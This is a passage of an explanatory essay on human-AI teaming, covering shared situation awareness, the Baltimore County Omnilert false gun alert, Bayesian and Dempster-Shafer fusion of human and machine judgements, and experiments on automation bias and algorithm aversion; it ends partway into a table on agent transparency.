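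ARLIS (2022), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes a rescue team with a driver, a navigator, a medic, a drone that searches for victims with thermal sensors and an AI-controlled ground vehicle that detects movement. The team needs to know where the victims are, which is taskwork, but it also needs to know about the state of its own members. If the driver is exhausted, for example, the team needs to know that before deciding who drives back.

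Endsley also separates transparency from explainability. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, transparency concerns the present and near future, such as what the system is doing and what it will do next. Explanations mostly cover what the system did and help people form a mental model of it. An officer with three minutes left needs to see that an identification rests on a single radar return, but should learn in training why the classifier reads such returns badly.

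The National Academies' list of what the person and the machine should each model (the task, the teammate and themselves) is similar, but Endsley chaired the committee, so the list is not independent support.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, concentrate on how the sharing happens. They start from the perceptual cycle, an older psychological theory in which a person's expectations guide what they look for and do, and what they find changes their expectations. They give the person and the AI system a cycle each, running between a mental model, actions and the world. A third cycle describes the team:

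- *Teaming understanding* is the team's joint account of the task, of its members and of how they communicate.
- *Teaming control* is the joint action, including who does which part.
- *The world* is the environment that the members share, which their actions change and which gives them new information.

A "transactive part" connects each individual cycle to the team's. It consists of whatever passes between a member and the team, so knowledge a member never shares does not become part of the team's understanding. On the frigate, the software might report that the aircraft is probably hostile, and the officer might add that an airliner left late on this route. The team uses both to plan its next step, in which the officer calls air traffic control while the software keeps the radar on the aircraft. The reply and the next radar sweep then start the cycle again.

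The framework also gives each item in a mental model a priority. People can keep only a few things at the centre of attention, while software can treat all items equally or reorder them freely. The computer can therefore have full access to a fact that is, for practical purposes, absent from the officer's thinking.

Gao and colleagues borrow five modes for dividing work between a person and a machine, and a team can switch between them. The machine can sharpen the person's perception, criticise the person's actions, act on the same controls at the same time, take over one function, or do everything. Gao and colleagues insist that people keep the final decision, but they also want safeguards against a suicidal pilot or a drunk driver. A machine that stops such a pilot overrules a human's final decision, so designers have to choose which principle takes priority in which cases.

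The framework synthesizes earlier theories, and Gao and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. The National Academies apply their requirements to AI systems as well as humans, but Gao and colleagues understate this earlier work by writing that the requirements cover only the human side. The framework's contribution is its emphasis on the exchange between members, which Gao and colleagues consider more critical than any one member's knowledge.

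*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), which builds on the framework, goes further and argues that AI agents must develop cognitive architectures that correspond to human psychological processes. The hiker example suggests that this requirement is too strong, because the computer and the dispatcher can use a common vocabulary to exchange the information they need, no matter how differently they process it.

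### Tool or teammate

Some critics object to calling AI systems "teammates." *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion among human-factors researchers, reports the view that AI systems cannot be teammates because they lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman worries that designers who think of software as a colleague may build systems that people cannot control.

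Defenders answer the first criticism by pointing out that search-and-rescue teams include dogs. A dog doesn't understand the mission as a human does, but it and its handler search together and respond to each other. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, accepts Shneiderman's concern and answers that designers should keep people in the leading role, with the final say. Xu, who also co-wrote the ATSA framework, concedes that AI was not yet an effective collaborator.

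The example of dogs shows that a teammate doesn't need a human mind, but a given program may still not qualify as a teammate. A handler trains with one dog for a long time and learns how far to trust its signals, while an officer may face a new version of the software after every update. Xu's answer also depends on what "final say" means in practice, because a person who formally decides but sees only the machine's conclusion has little basis for the decision.

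Designers can avoid the argument by asking which of a colleague's duties the software performs. A good colleague who raised a false alarm would make sure everyone who heard it also heard the correction. In Baltimore County, neither the software nor the people around it did this.

### The Baltimore County school alert

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. He put the empty packet in his pocket. He told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that minutes later police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the packet.

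The school district uses software from the company Omnilert, which searches video from more than 7,000 cameras for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's own staff look at what the software flags and forward some of it to the district. There, trained safety staff either validate an alert, in which case they call the police, or cancel it. Principals receive both alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The district's timeline of that evening is short:

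- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police department representative review it and cancel it.
- 7:17: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
- 7:23: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

So the reviewers had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the police arrived. The student and three friends sued Omnilert, the county and others in November 2026. Their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also say that officials cancelled the alert and that the cancellation was badly communicated.

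Police still came because the principal had not noticed the cancellation. The Banner reports the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. Enlarging the student's hand on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation text. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department, but this did not stop the response either.

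Accounts of what set off the software differ slightly. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, while a company spokesperson attributed it to how the packet was lit and other problems with the image. The student said police showed him the picture, and told The Banner that "it looked like a bag of chips".

False alarms were normal for this system. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts forwarded to the district required a call to the police. Of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than 4 would need the police. Some of the rest showed replica weapons or objects worth checking, so not all were errors. The lawsuit alleges that the software gave this image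 a 90 per cent probability of containing a gun. If scores like that were common among forwarded alerts, they were probably far too high.

The company and the district both said the technology had worked as intended. This is defensible for the detector alone, because its designers accept many false alarms on the expectation that people will check them, and people rejected this one within two minutes. But the system failed as a fusion of human and machine awareness in several of the senses in the table.

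The common display failed because the principal could look closely at the image without seeing its current status. The shared model failed because the safety office understood "alert" to mean a proposal awaiting review, while the principal treated it as something to report, although the district had intended it only as information. The police didn't receive a joint estimate either. The reviewers' judgement should have outweighed the software's, but the precinct acted on a report that contained only the alarm. Operator monitoring could have been as simple as checking whether each recipient had opened the cancellation, and the system would have had 11 minutes to send a reminder before the principal called.

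### Conditions for fusion

The most obvious requirement is that human corrections reach the machine picture. In Baltimore they did, but a correction also has to reach everyone who received the original claim, and appear where they will look. Anyone who opened the video link after 7:06 should have seen "cancelled, no gun seen" across the image, at any magnification. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot. Screenshots do not update, so each copy should at least carry a time and a reference number that the recipient can check.

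How the computer stores the correction also matters. VIStology's *The Challenge*, a page from Kokar's software company, explains that "not a threat" should be a fact the system stores and reasons with, not just the absence of a threat. If the software deletes a cancelled alert, a principal who calls about it later looks like the first person to report a gun. If it stores "three reviewers saw no gun at 7:06", it can match the call to that entry. On the frigate, the correction also has to persist through the next radar sweep. Otherwise, the classifier changes the aircraft back to hostile a few seconds after the officer marks it as an airliner.

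The absence of an alert from a detector is much weaker evidence than a reviewer's "no". Matthews reports that a student injured in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to identify the gunman's weapon before the first shot. Camera position, lighting and distance limit what such software can detect, so a screen should never display "no gun" just because the software raised no alert.

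Each claim has to include its source and how uncertain it is. The Baltimore alert began as a probability, but by the time it reached the first officer it was a report of a person with a weapon. The wording also obscured where the claim came from. A precinct that hears from a school's own officer may reasonably assume that somebody there saw a gun, when the only evidence was a camera image that the reviewers had already rejected. "Software flagged a possible gun on camera; reviewers saw none" is barely longer and would have given the police a reason to call the safety office first. The uncertainty in the reviewers' verdict should be reported too, since people who spend a minute or two on an image can miss a real weapon.

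Finally, disagreement has to stay visible. The principal and the reviewers drew different conclusions from the same alert, and the principal learned of the reviewers' verdict only after police had cleared the school grounds. Showing only the latest status would have prevented this mistake, but it would also hide a principal's justified doubt about a wrong cancellation. The district now tells administrators with concerns to contact its safety director directly, which gives them a way to raise such doubts. It has also retrained staff, although training does little about a phone screen that hides the cancellation. The inspector general recommended that everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that all recipients see alerts in the same format, which addresses that problem more directly.

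Keeping disagreements open takes time and attention, and the frigate's officer, with three minutes before the aircraft can fire, cannot discuss every label. Somebody needs the authority to decide what the aircraft is and act on that decision, but the display can still show that the lookout reported airline markings. If the aircraft then turns onto a civil air route, the officer will have two reasons to reconsider.

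## Combining a human judgement with a machine estimate

Combining a person's judgement with a machine's estimate of the same thing can give a more accurate answer than the better of the two alone. This works only if the person and the machine make different mistakes, and if whoever combines their answers knows roughly how reliable each one is. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weight to give each answer.

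### Two opinions about one site

The rule is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose 10 per cent of the sites in an area are hostile, so the odds that any one site is hostile are 1 to 9. A detector flags 90 per cent of hostile sites and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A flag is nine times as likely at a hostile site, so it multiplies the odds by nine. An analyst working independently says "hostile" for 80 per cent of hostile sites and 20 per cent of harmless ones, so a "hostile" call multiplies the odds by four.

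| Evidence about the site | Odds of hostile | Chance of hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Machine flags it | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Machine flags it, independent analyst says "hostile" | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| Machine flags it, independent analyst says "harmless" | 9 to 36 | 20% |
| Machine flags it, analyst repeats the flag | 9 to 9 | 50% |

Counting sites gives the same answer. Of 1,000 sites, 100 are hostile. The machine flags 90 of those and 90 harmless ones. The analyst then judges 72 of the flagged hostile sites and 18 of the flagged harmless ones to be hostile. That makes 90 sites, of which 72, or 80 per cent, are actually hostile.

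The machine alone makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 sites, missing 10 hostile ones and flagging 90 harmless ones. The analyst alone makes 200. If the team treats a site as hostile only when both classify it as hostile, it makes 46 mistakes, fewer than half as many as the machine alone. But 28 of those are missed hostile sites, compared with the machine's 10, so the combination is an improvement only if false alarms matter enough relative to missed hostile sites.

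A second opinion doesn't always help. If half the sites were hostile, a site that the machine flagged and the analyst disputed would still have a 69 per cent chance of being hostile, and the best guess would follow the machine every time. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) notes that a weighted vote between two judges can never be more accurate than the better one. The vote always follows the judge with more weight. Improving on that requires information beyond the two verdicts, such as how common hostile sites are or how sure each judge is about the site in question.

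### Counting the same evidence twice

In the table's last row, the analyst sees the flag and repeats it, perhaps out of automation bias. An analyst who always agrees with a flag does so equally often at hostile and harmless sites, so the agreement multiplies the odds by one and the chance that the site is hostile stays at 50 per cent. But the file now contains two confirmations, and a commander who treats them as independent will put the chance at 80 per cent. That commander will expect one in five of these sites to be harmless, when half of them are.

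Judges can also make the same errors without copying each other. Suppose many of the harmless sites that the machine flags contain decoys, so the analyst mistakes 60 per cent of the flagged harmless sites for hostile ones. The analyst still confirms 72 of the 90 hostile sites but now also confirms 54 of the 90 harmless ones, so a site that both judge hostile has only a 57 per cent chance of being hostile. Hiding the flag from the analyst would prevent copying but not these shared errors. The analyst would need different evidence, such as an intercepted signal or an image from another angle.

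Networks of computers have the same problem. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two systems that take turns sending each other their estimates, each treating what it receives as new. Suppose both start with the same estimate from the same source, with a variance (expected squared error) of 4. After one exchange, the receiver calculates a variance of 2. The reply brings the other system to 1.3, and the next message brings the first to 0.8, although neither has taken a new measurement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends covariance intersection when it is unknown how much information two estimates share. This method weights the estimates so that the result does not understate the error, however much they share. For a single number such as range, this means keeping the more precise estimate and ignoring the other.

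Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists moved towards the AI's answers but gave them too little weight. They also treated the AI's answers as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

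The double counting seems to explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who only underweight good advice still gain something from it, whereas people who ignore the overlap can end up worse off. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

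*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when AI advice should be withheld from a person who ignores the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If the overlap is small, the advice still helps. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. If it is high, the decision should always go to the person alone or, once the AI is good enough, to the AI alone. The model simplifies how people decide, but the radiology experiment had a similar result. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist or the AI alone, rather than a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction.

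### Rare threats

In security screening, almost everyone is harmless. Suppose the detector and the independent analyst are as good as before, but only 0.1 per cent of cases are hostile. A flag from the detector raises the chance that a case is hostile to 0.9 per cent, and the analyst's agreement raises it to 3.5 per cent. Out of 100,000 cases, both would pick out 72 of the 100 real threats, but also 1,998 harmless cases. A machine that catches 90 per cent of threats could flag no more than about 1 in 1,100 harmless cases if its flag alone is to mean at least an even chance of a threat.

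In New York City's trial of weapon scanners at 20 subway stations, police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News' *NYC's subway weapons scanning pilot program "objectively a failure," critics say*. Only about 4 per cent of scans raised a false alarm, but about nine in ten alarms were false even if every knife counts as a threat. A Legal Aid lawyer thought the knives were probably legal, since police mentioned no arrests. City officials argued that the scanners deterred criminals, but these figures don't measure deterrence.

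Most alerts can be correct even when targets are rare, if the false-alarm rate is very low. London's Metropolitan Police scan crowds for faces on a watchlist. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports about ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003 per cent. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests over the same year, or roughly one for every 3,000 faces. Wanted people were rarer than threats in the example above, but false alerts were even rarer. SW Londoner reports from deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people, a sample that the force considers too small to show bias.

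The British Transport Police then tried the technology at London railway stations and scanned over 330,000 faces. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports one false alert and no correct ones in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That false alert rate is almost exactly the Metropolitan Police's, but the cameras produced no correct alerts, either because hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past or because they missed those who did. So an agency that buys a detector because of its record elsewhere can't assume its alarms will be right as often.

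Rarity also makes the person checking more likely to miss a real case. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people comparing pairs of faces missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only a tenth were. The analyst's 80 per cent in the example would probably fall during a long shift in which 999 cases out of 1,000 were harmless.

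### Learning how reliable each judge is

The example took everyone's error rates as given, but Kerrigan and colleagues estimate them from past cases. They build a confusion matrix for the person, which is a table showing how often the person gives each label to each kind of object. They also calibrate the machine's confidence scores to match how often it is right. When the person labels a new object, they multiply the machine's probability for each kind of object by how often the person gives that label to objects of that kind, then rescale the results to add up to one.

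Suppose the machine gives a 60 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher and 40 per cent that it is a truck. The analyst says "truck", and past cases show that this analyst says "truck" for 90 per cent of trucks and 30 per cent of launchers. Multiplying the machine's probabilities by these rates gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for a launcher and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a truck, so the combined chance of a truck is 0.36 / 0.54, or 67 per cent. If the machine had given a 90 per cent chance of a launcher, the same answer from the analyst would have left that chance at 75 per cent, so the analyst's answer can reverse the machine's classification only when the machine's estimate is less certain.

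On a standard set of photographs in ten categories, the people in this study were wrong 4.62 per cent of the time, one of the models 6.10 per cent, and the combination 2.85 per cent. On harder, distorted images, the corresponding error rates were 9.99, 11.1 and 6.62 per cent. The method needed the machine's confidence as well as its labels. With the labels alone, it failed to find a useful combination on the first set. The confidence also had to be accurate, because an overconfident model's estimate outweighs the person's judgement. The inflated scores of the US Air Force's experimental targeting model would have outweighed almost any analyst's judgement until someone corrected the scores.

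Kerrigan and colleagues needed as few as ten labelled examples to estimate a table with 100 entries, because their method starts by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the machine. The human labels came from randomly chosen online workers, so the table describes an average worker rather than a particular analyst. The method also assumes that the person's and machine's errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that an ordinary confusion matrix can represent the person's contribution only under this assumption. The errors overlapped only weakly in these two image sets, but they may overlap more when an analyst is looking at a screen full of yellow boxes.

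Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimate the overlap between human and machine judgements instead of assuming it is zero. They asked 145 people to classify distorted images and state low, medium or high confidence, and ran several image classifiers on the same pictures. The correlation between a person's underlying scores and a machine's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A machine could therefore add more to a person's judgement than a second person could, even if the machine were somewhat less accurate.

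A person paired with a machine outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of machines only when the person and the machine were nearly equal in accuracy. Asking people how confident they were improved the result about as much as modelling which categories they tended to confuse. In an operations room, people could report their confidence with one extra click.

Knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong also helps people who combine the two judgements in their heads. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AI systems that were each correct 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better this separation was, the more often the final answers were more accurate than those of either the person or the AI alone.

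No fixed rule for combining a human judgement with a machine estimate can replace data on how their errors relate. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions. Even if the human and the machine both give perfectly calibrated probabilities, any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The paper identifies one arrangement that is guaranteed to avoid this, in which one of them decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

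### Dempster-Shafer combination

Some data-fusion systems use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. An ordinary probability of 50 per cent could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a detector can assign 0.5 to "hostile" and leave the other 0.5 uncommitted by assigning it to "hostile or harmless". If an analyst assigns 0.6 to "hostile" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, Dempster's rule multiplies the two uncommitted parts to get 0.2 and assigns the remaining 0.8 to "hostile". The rule assumes that the sources are independent, so if the analyst had copied the detector, the combined belief in "hostile" would still rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

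The best-known problem with Dempster's rule appears when sources strongly disagree. Suppose the detector assigns 0.9 to "launcher" and 0.1 to "bus", while the analyst assigns 0.9 to "fuel truck" and 0.1 to "bus". They overlap only on "bus", where the product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The rule discards the conflicting 0.99 and rescales the remaining 0.01 to 1, so the combined result is certainty that the vehicle is a bus, although both sources rated that unlikely. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares alternative rules on this example, which comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One moves the 0.99 to "don't know", and another assigns 0.81 to "launcher or fuel truck", which is closer to what a sensible officer would conclude.

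Bayes' rule would give the same odd answer if someone multiplied these numbers as probabilities, because each source gives zero to the other's first choice. If each source instead gave the other's first choice 1 per cent and lowered its own to 89, the bus would come out at 36 per cent and the other two at 32 each. Part of the problem is therefore that the sources rule out possibilities completely. Engineers sometimes reject results when the conflict exceeds a threshold, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that there is no theoretical basis for choosing that threshold. When conflict is very close to 1, Dempster's rule also divides by a tiny number, and *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* warns that rounding errors can then make the output unstable. For a weapon system, it seems safer to show the officer that the sources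 disagree than to compute a single answer from them.

### How combinations perform in experiments

In most experiments, a person sees the machine's suggestion and makes the final decision, without using a formula to combine the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between groups in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is demanding because researchers identify the better performer after seeing both scores, while an organisation may not know beforehand which to trust.

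The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

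Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. Combinations of person and machine lost accuracy on tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as in most target identification. On tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to count as a gain. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned person and machine separate parts of the job in advance, and their average effect was positive but not statistically significant.

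Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, they again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone, and by a wider margin than before (g = −0.35). Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, though these comparisons don't show that it caused them. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so the newest models are probably under-represented.

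Some recent experiments have found gains from combining people and AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly alone, and when they worked with the language model GPT-4o they outscored the model. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who could revise a language model's stock orders scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the person and the model. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* statistically pooled diagnoses from physicians and language models across more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, single models, and groups made up of only physicians or only models.

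These results are compatible with the negative average. The medical study combined the answers by calculation, as Kerrigan's and Steyvers's teams did, so nobody had to decide in the moment how much to trust the machine. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. If Steyvers and colleagues are right that the person and the machine need similar accuracy, people will have less to add on questions where both see the same evidence. People can still contribute information the machine lacks, as the radiologists did with the clinical history.

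### Laboratory tasks and command posts

The experiment by Mueller and colleagues is closer to security work than most. Participants judged 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 were mismatches, with help from a real face-recognition system that got every pair right. The researchers told them that the system had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests. Its help improved their scores, but none of the 110 participants did as well as the system, because they kept overruling it. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" also drifted towards answering "match", more so than those who saw a similarity score. A wrong "match" lets someone through on another person's passport.

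The participants, however, were Londoners working online for £4.50, and they faced no consequences if they let an impostor through. Mueller and colleagues suggest that border officers who know the consequences of a miss might be less biased, and call for a study with police and border staff. Time pressure may have the opposite effect, since *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on the algorithm when they were rushed. People in a command post face both high stakes and time pressure, and these experiments can't show which would matter more.

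A command post also differs in ways that undermine the calculations. The enemy chooses what to show, so last month's error rates may not hold after a change of camouflage. Several people see the same map and hear each other's opinions before giving their own, so they can all end up adopting a senior officer's guess. Radiologists resemble military analysts more than online workers do, because they are professionals who read ambiguous images, but no one is trying to deceive them.

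The true answers are the hardest thing to reproduce in military use. Researchers know what each photograph shows, while an army may learn what was at a site only if it strikes or captures it, and those sites are not typical of the rest. Kerrigan and colleagues have a version of their method that needs no true answers and instead infers a person's reliability from how their labels fit the machine's probabilities. That version could fail badly in a command post, because an analyst who copied every flag would look extremely reliable. To measure reliability accurately, an army would have to record some judgements before the analyst sees the machine's answer and include some sites whose contents it already knows.

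## Whether people stay aware when machines do the watching

A supervisor can catch a machine's mistakes only while following the situation. This gets harder as the machine becomes more reliable, because the supervisor practises the task less, looks at the raw data less and understands less of what is going on. When the machine does fail, the supervisor has to intervene with weaker skills and an outdated understanding of the situation.

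*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to watching. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

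Taking over is also hard because skills fade without use and because the operator needs to know what the process has been doing lately. In manually controlled plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no such time, and neither would the frigate's officer, with three minutes before the aircraft can fire. Automation can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

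Better automation can still be worth having. Suppose the frigate's software mislabels 10 aircraft in every 1,000 and the officer catches 8 of those errors, so 2 get through. A better version mislabels only 2, but the officer now rarely sees a mistake and catches just one in five, so an average of 1.6 get through. The ship is slightly safer, but the officer's checking now prevents 0.4 errors per 1,000 aircraft instead of 8. A navy that still counts on the officer as its main safeguard is mistaken, because the ship's safety now depends mostly on the software.

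Researchers call the difficulty of taking back control from an automated system the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. People with poorer awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended heavily on their level of control. They most likely lost awareness because they went from actively working on the problem to passively following the machine's work. If so, putting more information on the screen will only partly help.

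### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. It can lead to errors of commission, such as an officer ordering a launch because of a wrong "hostile" label, and errors of omission, such as an officer overlooking an incoming missile because the software raised no alert. As Bainbridge's argument implies, people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

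In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, final version 2024) tested how much people rely on advice in a military task. They recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

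Respondents changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. This understates how much the advice influenced them, because they had no reason to change an answer that the advice agreed with. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted people in about half the rounds, however accurate their own answers were. They may therefore have switched to the advised answer in nearly half of all disagreements.

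Reliance on the AI also varied with what Horowitz and Kahn call AI background, an index of people's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

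The curve measures how often people switched, not how often they were wrong. Switching after correct advice is right, so a rate of 16 per cent isn't necessarily better than one of 25 per cent. Few people were at the top of the index, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experiment is good evidence that reliance on AI varies with background, but weak evidence that experts rely on it by the right amount.

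Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated right advice from wrong, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores, age and several other differences.

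The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the matched public sample. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that military training produced this apparent good judgement. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The experiment could detect only errors of commission, since nobody had a chance to miss something that the AI had failed to flag.

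### Rejecting good advice

People also reject machine advice they should take, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm aversion* that people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person. An officer who has dealt with a dozen false alarms may therefore ignore a real one. Distrust can also waste effort. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

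Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably much too high. The 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 of their rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed were counted as rejecting its advice.

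*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study run by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, provides better evidence of aversion to AI among soldiers. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and used a replica of a real AI system for military targeting. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was greatest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

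This result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But comparing two sources doesn't measure how carefully people checked either. Someone who only glanced at each case but approved 90 per cent of the officers' targets and 80 per cent of the software's would still appear averse to algorithms. The participants also hadn't spent weeks approving targets from a system that was nearly always right, where, by Bainbridge's argument, supervision should be worst. Shereshevsky describes the research as a single study with clear limitations.

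The same unit, or even the same person, can make both kinds of error. An officer might distrust the software after a week of false alarms and still assume that nothing is in the sky when the screen is empty. A general instruction to trust the machine less would reduce the second error but increase the first.

### Showing what the machine is doing

Transparency can help operators tell good advice from bad. It means showing them, during use, what the machine detects, the reasons for its recommendation and what it predicts. In 2014 Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, whose three levels roughly follow Endsley's.

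| Level | What the display shows | On the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine perceives, is doing and is trying to achieve | "Tracking one aircraft at 40 nautical miles. Proposed label: hostile." |
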